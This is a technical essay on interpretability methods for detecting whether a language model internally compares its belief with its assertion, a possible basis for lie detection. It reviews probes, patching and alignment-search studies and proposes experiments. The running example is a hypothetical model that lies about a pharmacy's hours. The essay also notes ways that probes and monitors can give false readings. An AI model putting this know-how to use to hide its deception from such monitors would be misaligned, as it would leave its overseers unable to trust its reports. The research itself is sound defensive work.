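A grid like this could include both "believes" and "says" as relations, with separate cells for what the model believes about the pharmacy and what it has said about it. Dai and colleagues tested relations such as where people were born, live and work.

The two accounts also report different results on whether one code serves every subject. Binding IDs transferred between tasks, but a grid learned on one subject often failed on another until Dai and colleagues shifted the activations. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and Steinhardt transferred only the differences between labels, which a constant shift doesn't change. But Dai and colleagues calculated a separate shift for each cell. This lines up the cells' average positions automatically, so the better fit afterwards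 is weak evidence for a shared code.

The choice of question may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Dai and colleagues asked indirect questions ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?") so that the model couldn't answer by matching surface text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked direct questions and found that models do match names. Models probably have several ways to bind facts and use whichever the question allows. For a mismatch signal, there is good causal evidence that models can match two items about the same thing when both are in the prompt, but not yet that they can match a belief with an assertion of their own.

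### Whose belief?

A network can match a statement to the right proposition but compare it with the wrong person's belief. This is a particular risk with lies. If a model believes the pharmacy is open but tells Alice it is closed, the model may also represent that Alice will believe the pharmacy is closed if the lie succeeds. Comparing the statement with her belief instead of the model's own would reveal no mismatch.

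Models can track two people's beliefs separately, at least in simple stories. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and might not see what the other does. They asked models what one character believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes is in the cup.

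According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, container and drink a number for its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", the model stores the drink's number together with the numbers for Carla and the cup, which act as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their numbers to the last position, where they act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the number "second drink". A second lookup uses that number to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

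Their best evidence comes from patching. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea". They then copied the activations at the last position from this story into the run on the original story. Copying them after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B made the model answer "tea", because it had already retrieved that word in the second story. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the activations contain only a pointer to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 examples, although the researchers used only stories that the model had already answered correctly.

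When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another code that represents who sees whom. It uses this code to retrieve information about Carla and update the beliefs it attributes to Bob.

These experiments show that a model can connect a belief to the right character, but they don't show whether it connects its own beliefs to itself in the same way. Bob and Carla are words in the prompt, so the model can attach their numbers to those words. A belief that comes from training may have no such word, and the model may not need to represent who holds it until it makes a statement about that belief.

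### The belief at the right time

Beliefs also change during a conversation. Suppose the model sincerely says that the pharmacy is open, and the user replies that it closed an hour ago. The assertion s is still "open", but the belief b is now "closed". Comparing the two gives m = 1, although the model has not lied. To tell a corrected mistake from a lie, the network has to compare the statement with the belief it had when it made it.

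Language models don't seem to keep an up-to-date record of a changing situation. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and instructions to add, remove or move objects, then asked what one box contained. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted whether a mentioned object was in the box asked about with almost 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%), but predicted which box an object was in with less than 30% accuracy (chance is 12%).

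The model seems to gather the relevant facts all at once, when the question makes clear which box matters. If it had instead worked through the changes to that box in order, layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

If beliefs about the pharmacy work like this, the model may have no stored b to compare with its statement. Making a statement about the pharmacy might prompt the model to work out b, since it raises the question of whether the pharmacy is open. If the model reconsiders the statement later, it might work out b again from everything in the conversation, including the user's correction. The older activations are still available, because later text can't change them, but they help only if the model computed b there.

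Models handle removal particularly badly. Tang and colleagues found that when an instruction removes an object from a box, the model marks the object with a tag that suppresses its name in the answer, whichever box the question is about. They used this to predict several kinds of error, which then appeared in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag fixed some of these errors. If a model handled "the pharmacy is no longer open" in the same way, it could lose track of the fact that the bakery is still open.

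## What can a probe that compares two activations show?

When the belief b and the assertion s are at different token positions, a researcher can give a probe both activation vectors, x from the belief's position and y from the assertion's. Whether the probe can read the mismatch m depends on how it combines them. A probe that multiplies x and y can read m from any network that carries b and s, so its success does not show that the network itself compares them.

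### Adding and multiplying

The simplest approach joins x and y end to end and trains a linear probe on the longer vector. Its score is

w · x + w′ · y,

which is again a weighted sum of b and s if x carries only the belief and y only the assertion, so it can't separate matches from mismatches.

A bilinear probe computes xᵀ W y instead, a weighted sum of every product of an entry of x with an entry of y. Write belief and assertion as +1 or −1. Let u be a direction that reads the belief, so that u · x = b, and v a direction that reads the assertion, so that v · y = s. Now choose W = u vᵀ, the table whose entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j. The score is then

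xᵀ W y = (u · x)(v · y) = bs.

| Cell | u · x | v · y | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes open, says open | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| believes closed, says closed | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| believes open, says closed | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| believes closed, says open | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the product separates the matches from the mismatches.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes the bilinear score for a fixed x as an ordinary linear probe on y with weights Wᵀx. With W = u vᵀ, those weights are b v, so the belief sets the sign of the assertion probe. A researcher with separate probes for belief and assertion could set that sign by hand.

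Real activations also contain a constant part, which can make the probe fail. If u · x is 2 + b instead of b, the score becomes 2s + bs. Matches then score 3 and −1, and mismatches score −3 and 1, so no threshold separates them. Subtracting the average activation at each position fixes this, as does adding an entry that is always 1 to both vectors.

### The family of pairwise probes

The table gives the number of weights, excluding thresholds, for a model whose activations have 4,096 entries. The last column assumes that x carries only b and y carries only s, except in the bottom row, where one vector z carries both.

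| Probe | Score | Weights | Can it read m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, vectors joined | w · x + w′ · y | 8,192 | no |
| Linear, difference | w · (x − y) | 4,096 | no |
| Distance, 8 rows in B | ‖Bx − By‖² | 32,768 | yes |
| Bilinear, rank 8 | xᵀ W y | 65,536 | yes |
| Bilinear, full | xᵀ W y | 16,777,216 | yes |
| Quadratic, one activation | zᵀ Q z | 8,390,656 | yes |

The rank of W is the smallest number of terms of the form u vᵀ that add up to W. A rank-1 bilinear probe can compute XOR, which the linear probe on the joined vectors can't, even though both have 8,192 weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to which relations a probe can compute.

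A linear probe on the difference between two activations suits relations in which that difference is fixed. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on analogies and found that it adds roughly the same vector each time to get from an entity to its counterpart. A mismatch has no fixed difference, because b − s is positive for one kind of mismatch and negative for the other.

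A distance probe squares the difference between two activations, so both kinds of mismatch give a positive value. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced it in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to study grammar. They looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two words' activations equal the number of steps between those words in the sentence's syntax tree. They found one for ELMo and for BERT, two early language models, but not for their baseline representations. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that trees rebuilt from these distances had 82.5% of their links correct for BERT and 77.0% for ELMo.

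The distance probe applies the same B to both vectors, which is a drawback when testing for honesty. By the time the model has produced its answer, y may contain the belief as well as the assertion. Suppose that x = b u and y = b u + s v. Then x − y = −s v, so the squared distance is ‖Bv‖² in all four cells and does not depend on m. A bilinear probe can still recover m from the same vectors, because it can take the belief from x and the assertion from y.

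In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a different formula could improve on the distance probe without adding weights. They ran it on BERT in six languages. A version based on exp(−‖Bx − By‖² / 2σ²) recovered more of the syntax tree in every language, for example 62.8% of the links in English instead of 58.0%, and 57.0% in Tamil instead of 48.5%. A polynomial version did worse than the original in four of the six languages, so non-linearity alone doesn't explain the improvement. White and colleagues suggest that the exponential formula works because it resembles attention, which also takes the exponential of a comparison between two vectors. If so, a pairwise probe can indicate which relations an attention head could compute in one step, though the head might never compute them.

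### What these probes have found

The most impressive result for bilinear probes comes from small models trained on invented families. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is the parent of B" fails to infer that B is the child of A. They generated 1,000 families of ten people and trained 12-layer transformers on facts such as who is whose husband or daughter. For half the families, they left out every fact about mothers and fathers, which a model could infer from the remaining facts. Some models learned to infer the missing facts almost perfectly, while others memorised the training facts and failed on the missing ones.

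Kim and colleagues then fitted one matrix M for each relation so that the score sᵀ M o, where s and o are the activations for two people, would be high when the relation holds. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. A probe that used the family and the relation but not the first person would be right a third of the time. In a model that had learned to infer the missing facts, this bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers. In a model that hadn't, its accuracy stayed low and was often close to a third. Probes that treated a relation as a fixed step or as a linear map did poorly in both models. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the linear map was estimated from only ten examples per relation.

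The two models had the same design and training data, so the probe's own ability can't explain the gap between them. But the gap doesn't prove that the successful model relates the two people internally, because the other model may not encode each person's place in the family in a form that any bilinear probe could use. Kim and colleagues also report that the transposed matrix for "husband" works for "wife", but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mᵀ gives every reversed pair exactly the score that M gave the original pair. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave a matrix that worked for "father", which is stronger evidence. These results all come from synthetic data, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

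Cao and colleagues found much less tidy results in pretrained models. They took pairs of nouns from different sentences and trained a bilinear probe to classify whether one noun is a kind of the other ("robin" and "bird"), a part of it, a synonym, an opposite, or unrelated. With one full matrix for each of the seven classes, such a probe has about 117 million weights on Llama 3.1 8B. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. They also trained the probe on random vectors to measure how well it could do from label frequencies alone, and subtracted that score.

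On Llama, the probe recognised the more general term with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.49, or 0.25 after the subtraction. Synonymy, the relation most like a match between belief and assertion, had the lowest score on Llama, 0.10 after the subtraction, and no model scored above 0.12 on it. So even a very large bilinear probe doesn't detect every relation that people can see in its inputs. Cao and colleagues used the models' final layer for these results and removed easy synonym pairs such as "bird" and "birds".

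Quadratic probes, which multiply entries within one activation, have a more practical use. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used them to flag harmful requests to language models. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt to get one vector z, and scored it with a truncated polynomial classifier:

score = w₀ + w · z + sum over k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64 of λ_kr (u_kr · z)ᵏ.

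The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. A monitor can stop early on clear cases and compute the higher powers only when the result is uncertain. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on the test set, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
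| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, although Oldfield and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in accuracy for some categories of harmful request. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of probe. Every probe scored between 95 and 98.5 on held-out examples from the training set, but roughly ten points or more lower on the test set.

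These small gains don't indicate how much multiplication would help with mismatch, because linear probes already do well on harmful requests and leave little room for the products to improve accuracy. On a balanced four-cell dataset where no activation carries m, a fitted linear probe does no better than chance, and adding a single product could raise its accuracy to nearly 100%.

### Who makes the comparison?

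Suppose a researcher takes activation x from a conversation in which the model believes that a pharmacy is open, and activation y from another conversation in which it says that a museum is closed. No run of the network contained both activations. A bilinear probe can still classify them as disagreeing, because it needs only a readable belief in x and a readable assertion in y. So when the same probe succeeds on a belief and an assertion from one conversation, this shows that both were present, but not that the network related them.

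Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised a general form of this objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether high accuracy means that a representation encodes some structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Most of the available responses deal with memorisation, but a probe can compare two yes-or-no values without memorising anything.

One response is to restrict the rank of W, since a full matrix has 16.8 million weights and could fit almost any labelling of a few thousand training pairs. A low rank is also enough for syntax. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) recounts that Hewitt and Manning's distance probe stopped improving at about rank 64. But XOR needs only rank 1, so the probe can still compare b and s unless the product is removed altogether. Even comparing ten possible cities needs only rank 2 if there is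 little noise, because the probe can map the cities to ten evenly spaced points on a unit circle, where a city's dot product is 1 with itself and 0.81 with its nearest neighbours.

Control labels are another response. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent in a sentence, then trained the same probes on arbitrary labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Only a probe that memorises these assignments can succeed. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

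| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with 40% of inputs randomly dropped in training | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe could evidently memorise a lot, and the MLP did slightly better on the arbitrary rule than on real grammar. A newer version of the test shuffles the real labels among examples that share an irrelevant property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone predicts part of the result. For a mismatch probe, a researcher could shuffle the labels among examples of the same proposition, so that the control probe can use the topic but not the relation.

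*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task is one that only memorises, so control tasks measure little besides a probe's ability to memorise. A rank-1 probe that multiplies b and s would fail on random labels and so get a high selectivity score, even though the probe itself makes the whole comparison.

Testing on held-out propositions also helps detect memorisation. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2020), who trained a probe to recognise when one word is a more general term for another. Its accuracy was above 90% when it had seen one of the two words in training and below 60% when it had seen neither. The probe had mostly learned facts about particular words. A mismatch probe could likewise memorise facts about pharmacies and museums, so the training and test sets should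 share no propositions. The size of each set should be judged by its number of different propositions, because many examples can come from only a few. For instance, the 95,066 pairs of opposites in Cao and colleagues' data come from only 137 pairs of meanings. But a probe that has found general directions for belief and assertion will also work on new propositions, even if the probe, rather than the network, is comparing the two.

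The most useful response is to look for m with a linear probe at a later layer. If the probe succeeds on balanced cells, the network must have already combined b and s. The probe needs to be linear because a quadratic probe on the later activation could multiply a copied belief by the assertion, and the same objection would apply.

Even if the probe succeeds, the network may be combining b and s for no purpose, as LLaMA-2 seemed to do with "Alice" and "not". Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the combination. The probe can also fail when the network does compare b and s, because the comparison can remain in the attention weights or take a non-linear form.

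### A protocol for belief and assertion

A pairwise test of honesty could begin with a few hundred yes-or-no questions on which the model has a stable belief, half of which it would answer "yes" if it answered according to that belief. Each prompt asks a question and then tells the model which answer to give. Every question appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the four combinations of belief and answer are equally common. The instruction never mentions lying or honesty, so its wording doesn't reveal m. An answer given on instruction is more like an actor's line than a lie, so researchers should repeat any positive result with prompts that give the model a reason to mislead someone.

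The vector x comes from the last token of the question. Later text can't affect it, so it can't contain the assertion. The vector y comes from the answer word, where s is available from the first layer. (A researcher interested in planned answers could use the position just before it.)

In the earlier example of a 24-layer model that finishes computing its belief in layer 15, the researcher takes x from layer 15 and y from each layer in turn. The network can't combine the two before layer 16, so when y comes from layer 2, any success at predicting m must come from the bilinear probe. This result is a baseline for how well the probe does without the network's help.

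A second baseline needs no labels for m at all. The researcher trains one linear probe for belief on x and another for assertion on y, and multiplies their answers. If the belief probe is right 90% of the time and the assertion probe 98%, and their errors are independent, the product is right about m whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884.

A bilinear probe that scores about 88% has then found nothing beyond the two inputs.

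Mixed pairs can show what a trained bilinear probe relies on. The researcher pairs the belief vector from one question with the answer vector from another, and tests whether the probe can detect if that belief and that answer disagree. A probe that multiplies b and s will be about as accurate as before. But if the network has already written m at the answer word, a probe with the constant entries can read m from the answer vector alone. On mixed pairs, it would then output whether the second question's answer matched the second question's belief. Its accuracy would fall to 50%, because that match is unrelated to whether the first belief and the second answer disagree.

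The results can then come out in several ways, assuming balanced cells and held-out questions throughout.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| No linear probe finds the belief in x or the assertion in y | The positions or layers are wrong for a pairwise test. |
| The product of the two linear probes works, but the bilinear probe fails | The fitting has gone wrong, perhaps because there are too few questions or the activations still contain their average. |
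| The bilinear probe works, but no linear probe finds m at the answer word | Both inputs are present, and nothing yet suggests that the network compares them. |
| A linear probe finds the belief at the answer word, but not m | Attention has brought the belief to the right place. A later MLP could compare it with the answer, but there is no sign that one does. |
| A linear probe finds m at the answer word from layer 16 or later | The network has combined belief and assertion. The next step is to compare m with meaningless XORs. |
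| A linear probe finds m before layer 16 | The prompts probably give m away, or the model computes its belief earlier than the researcher thought. |
| A linear probe finds m at the answer word, but none finds the belief in x | The network may look up the fact and check the answer in a single step, or the prompts may give m away. |

A probe can score slightly above 50% by chance. With 400 independent test examples, a probe that guesses will typically score within 2.5 points of 50%, so 53% is weak evidence of a real effect, while 60% would be hard to explain by luck. Two answers to the same question aren't independent, so 400 examples from 200 questions give a less precise estimate than 400 independent examples would.

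## What experiment would show that a mismatch feature exists in its own right?

The most direct experiment would turn on the mismatch m inside a model while the belief b and the assertion s still agree, then check whether the model behaves as if it had contradicted its belief. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, because b and s determine m. A network can be in this state only if it stores m separately from b and s.

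### Three hypotheses and four tests

Suppose a probe predicts m from a model's activations. The network may have compared b and s and stored the result along a separate direction, which later layers read. It may instead keep only b and s and compare them in a later layer when an output depends on the result, so m has no direction at the layer under test. Or the network may never compare them, and the probe makes the comparison.

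To tell these hypotheses apart, a researcher needs a behaviour that might depend on m, such as whether the model corrects itself in its next sentence. The table assumes that the four combinations of belief and assertion are equally common.

| Test | Stored mismatch | Comparison on demand | No comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions for b and s, then decode m | A linear probe still reads m. | No probe reads m. | No probe reads m. |
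| Train a linear probe on some cells and propositions, test it on others | It still works. | It fails on the new cells. | It fails on the new cells. |
| Patch only the candidate subspace for m, with the readouts of b and s unchanged | The model starts or stops correcting itself. | Nothing changes. | Nothing changes. |
| Change the belief at an earlier layer | m flips and the corrections change. Holding m at its old value cancels the change. | The corrections change, but there is no m direction to flip or hold. | The corrections don't depend on whether b and s agree. |

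Removing b and s matters most for non-linear probes, which could otherwise multiply the two. Removing them doesn't rule out an accidental combination like the XOR of "Alice" and "not" in LLaMA-2. A direction for such a combination would pass the decoding and transfer tests, but patching it shouldn't change what the model does.

The transfer test can fail even if the network stores m. If the researcher trains a probe on three cells and leaves out "believes closed, says open", the probe can fit the training data using only b and s, because a line can separate three corners of a square however they are labelled. Belief and assertion are again written as +1 or −1, with perpendicular directions u for b, v for s and z for their product. If u and v are equally long, the probe with the widest margin classifies the missing cell correctly only when z is more than 1.22 times as long as u. The researcher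 can solve this problem by first removing the directions for b and s, so that the cells differ only in m. The researcher has to estimate those directions from other propositions, for which all four cells are available.

Patching m alone also meets a condition that philosophers place on representation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Their example is a circuit with a variable for whether two faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and a researcher sets the variable to "different", the circuit gives the wrong answer. A mismatch feature should likewise be able to misrepresent whether belief and output match.

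When the researcher changes the model's belief at an earlier layer, the effect should depend on what the model has said. Changing the belief from open to closed should make the model start correcting itself if it has said "open", and stop correcting itself if it has said "closed". A direct effect of the belief, such as a habit of adding remarks about closed shops, would be in the same direction in both cases.

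### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a form of patching in which researchers use an explicit algorithm to predict the result. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copy one internal value from the source run into the base run. They then make the same swap in the algorithm, using the variable thought to correspond to that value, and check whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output. Researchers can also swap the stored activations of earlier tokens, for example to test whether a model keeps a record of its intended output.

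Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes AND. It turns two inputs, each 0 or 1, into two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂.

It outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. One algorithm for AND stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks that both are 1. Does h₁ hold the first input?

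With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first input with 1 changes the algorithm's answer to yes. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54 and the network's answer is still no, so h₁ does not correspond to the algorithm's first input.

The hidden layer still represents the first input, but in a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron, because the layer has rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the network answers yes, as the algorithm predicts.

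### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from the results of many swaps:

1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here it could compute m = b XOR s and correct itself if m = 1.
2. Choose a layer and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
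3. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the right answer after each swap.
4. Rotate both activations with a matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
5. Run the rest of the network and compare its answer with the algorithm's.
6. Adjust R slightly to reduce the errors, and repeat. The network's weights never change.

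In symbols, the patched activation in step 4 is

h_new = R⁻¹ [ (I − P) R h_base + P R h_source ],

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The method's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the subspace holds m. Let b and s be the base's values for belief and assertion, and let b′ and s′ be the source's. Suppose the model corrects itself whenever belief and assertion disagree. The algorithm predicts that the model will act on b′ XOR s′ after the swap.

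| What the subspace carries | What the model acts on after the swap | Accuracy on balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| m, which later layers read | b′ XOR s′ | 100% |
| both b and s | b′ XOR s′ | 100% |
| only b | b′ XOR s | 50% |
| only s | b XOR s′ | 50% |
| nothing that later layers read | b XOR s | 50% |

A subspace scores equally well whether it carries the mismatch or both the belief and the assertion, because in the second case a later layer can compare the copied values. The researcher therefore needs a second stage to search within the subspace for a smaller one that carries only the belief or only the assertion.

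### A stored relation and a pair of words

Geiger and colleagues ran both stages on two tasks and got opposite results. In the first task, hierarchical equality, the network sees four objects and has to decide whether the relation within the first pair (equal or different) is the same as within the second. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). A three-layer network learned this task perfectly, including for objects it hadn't seen in training.

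The other task is about entailment. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. With "not" in both sentences, the answer reverses. For example, "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments", because people may be playing other instruments. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved this task perfectly too, and looked for one variable for negation and another for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word that replaces it in the second.

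The table gives interchange intervention accuracy. The ranges cover different sizes of network or subspace.

| Variable | Equality network, layer 1 | BERT, layer 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's two variables together | 0.88–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| One relation alone | 0.85–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one object or word | 0.49–0.52 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Identity of one object or word, inside the relation's subspace | 0.50–0.51 | 0.97–0.98 |

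In the equality network, the subspace for "the first two objects are the same" contained no usable record of which object came first, so the network had apparently compared the objects and stored the result. In BERT, the subspace that seemed to hold the entailment relation split almost perfectly into one part for each word. Geiger and colleagues describe it as a "data structure" made of two word identities. BERT solved the task, so it must have combined the words somewhere, but at layer 9 it still represented them separately.

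These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same pairs that the search trained on, and each is the best of three runs. This doesn't explain the contrast between the two tasks, since it applies equally to both. One would expect BERT's result from a language model that compares belief and assertion only on demand. A researcher who stopped after the first stage would wrongly report a mismatch feature.

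Finding the equality subspace also required looking at the right layer. By layer 3, the score for the two equalities had fallen to about 0.5, probably because the network had already combined them into its final answer.

### Same and different in images

Larger networks can store a relation as well. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, fine-tuned vision transformers on images with two pairs of coloured shapes. Two objects count as the same only if both their shape and their colour match, and the model has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. There were 256 possible objects and 6,400 training images. On new images, a model based on CLIP reached 98.3% accuracy and one based on DINOv2 reached 98.2%. (CLIP and DINOv2 are image models trained on well over 100 million pictures each.)

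Attention in the CLIP model followed the order the task suggests. In the early layers, patches of an object attended mainly to the same object, most strongly at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 5, and attention between the pairs came later.

Lepori and colleagues trained linear probes to read "same" or "different" for each pair. From about layer 5 onwards, the probes were almost always right. The researchers then took pairs that were the same and added the probe's direction for "different" to the model's activations. At layer 5, this reliably made the model treat the pair as different. As a control, they added the direction for the relation the pair already had, which had little effect. They got similar results with DINOv2.

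The direction is unlikely to have worked by changing the apparent shape or colour of an object. The researchers had also used distributed alignment search to swap shapes and colours, and from layer 5 onwards those swaps no longer changed the model's answer as intended. The direction also could not have worked simply by favouring one final answer. Changing one pair from "same" to "different" should turn a yes into a no if the other pair is "same", and a no into a yes if the other pair is "different", so a push towards "no" would get only the first case right.

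After layer 5, the probes stayed accurate, but adding the direction soon stopped working. By then the objects' patches were attending almost entirely to the background, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model had moved its processing there. The probes were probably reading an old copy of the relation that later layers no longer used. So if steering fails at one layer, the direction may still have mattered at an earlier one. The same caveat applies to failed attempts to steer a language model along a deception direction.

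Three other pretrained models were less accurate on the task (87.7% to 93.4%), and the intervention worked much less well in all three. Lepori and colleagues also halved and doubled the length of the direction for two of them, but this didn't help much. These models evidently compared objects fairly well without a single direction for "different" that applied to every pair. A language model could similarly detect some of its own contradictions without a general mismatch feature.

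A model without pretraining didn't learn the task, scoring 50.1%. It reached 94.1% only after the researchers added two training objectives, which rewarded it for storing shape and colour separately and for comparing objects in stages. Like the Othello network, these models needed the relation for their task, but a language model may not need it.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search searches only over rotations of the activations, so it can miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. More flexible maps from activations to variables could find such a variable, but they can also appear to find a mismatch feature where the network has none.

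A network that stores only b and s can still be described as storing belief and mismatch, because s = b XOR m and an invertible non-linear map can convert one description into the other. Swapping m in this description while keeping b fixed flips s, so the model behaves exactly as the algorithm predicts even though nothing in it stores m. The patching test therefore requires the readouts of both b and s to stay unchanged.

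Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result: with unrestricted maps, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer;
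- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

A sufficiently complicated map can then identify which inputs a swapped state came from and send that state to an activation that gives the required answer.

Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. On hierarchical equality, a flexible map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. On sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana", flexible maps reached 100% in language models with random weights.

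Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem with rotations. The search for a rotation could not raise the score above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Large language models have very wide layers, so researchers who find a mismatch subspace should repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights.

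Testing on new contents catches some of the false alignments. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the new names, presumably because it had learned how to steer the network for particular names. But flexible maps did generalise to ordinary test sets that reused the training names, so the training and test data must not share contents.

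Researchers can also go back to linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's learning of the task, while an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. If that is still true, researchers lose little by restricting the search to linear maps.

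A low score is also hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps scored only about 50% when used to find the identity of the first object in the equality task. Further experiments suggested that the network did encode the object but the map was too weak to isolate it. This slightly weakens the claim that the equality network had discarded the objects' identities, since that claim also rests on a failure to find them.

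### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, even if the network never connects the two.

They begin with a deliberately absurd rule, that "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. No competent English model follows this rule. Now add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and that another direction controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both subjects are singular:

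man: (−2, −1)

woman: (2, −1).

Suppose we take the direction halfway between the two axes and copy the woman's value along it into the man's activation. The difference between the activations is (4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2). The man's activation becomes (0, 1), and the verb turns plural. The patch changes the output as the absurd rule predicts, using a neuron that the model never reads.

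Real models don't need an artificial neuron for this, because they have many directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the output in question. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make the connection if the two classes of input are far enough apart and tightly enough clustered. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia 1B, they found a map that made gender control the verb by rotating the activations and then applying a general linear map to only two coordinates.

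Their other example is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might store whether it needs to carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found a subspace that changed the answers as predicted. When the researchers deleted this subspace, the model's accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. They could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which should not be possible with a real carry variable.

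A mismatch feature could be an artifact of the same kind. The network might contain an accidental XOR of b and s that it doesn't use, and a separate direction that makes it correct itself. A search could combine the two into a single direction that passes the patching test and leaves the readouts of b and s unchanged.

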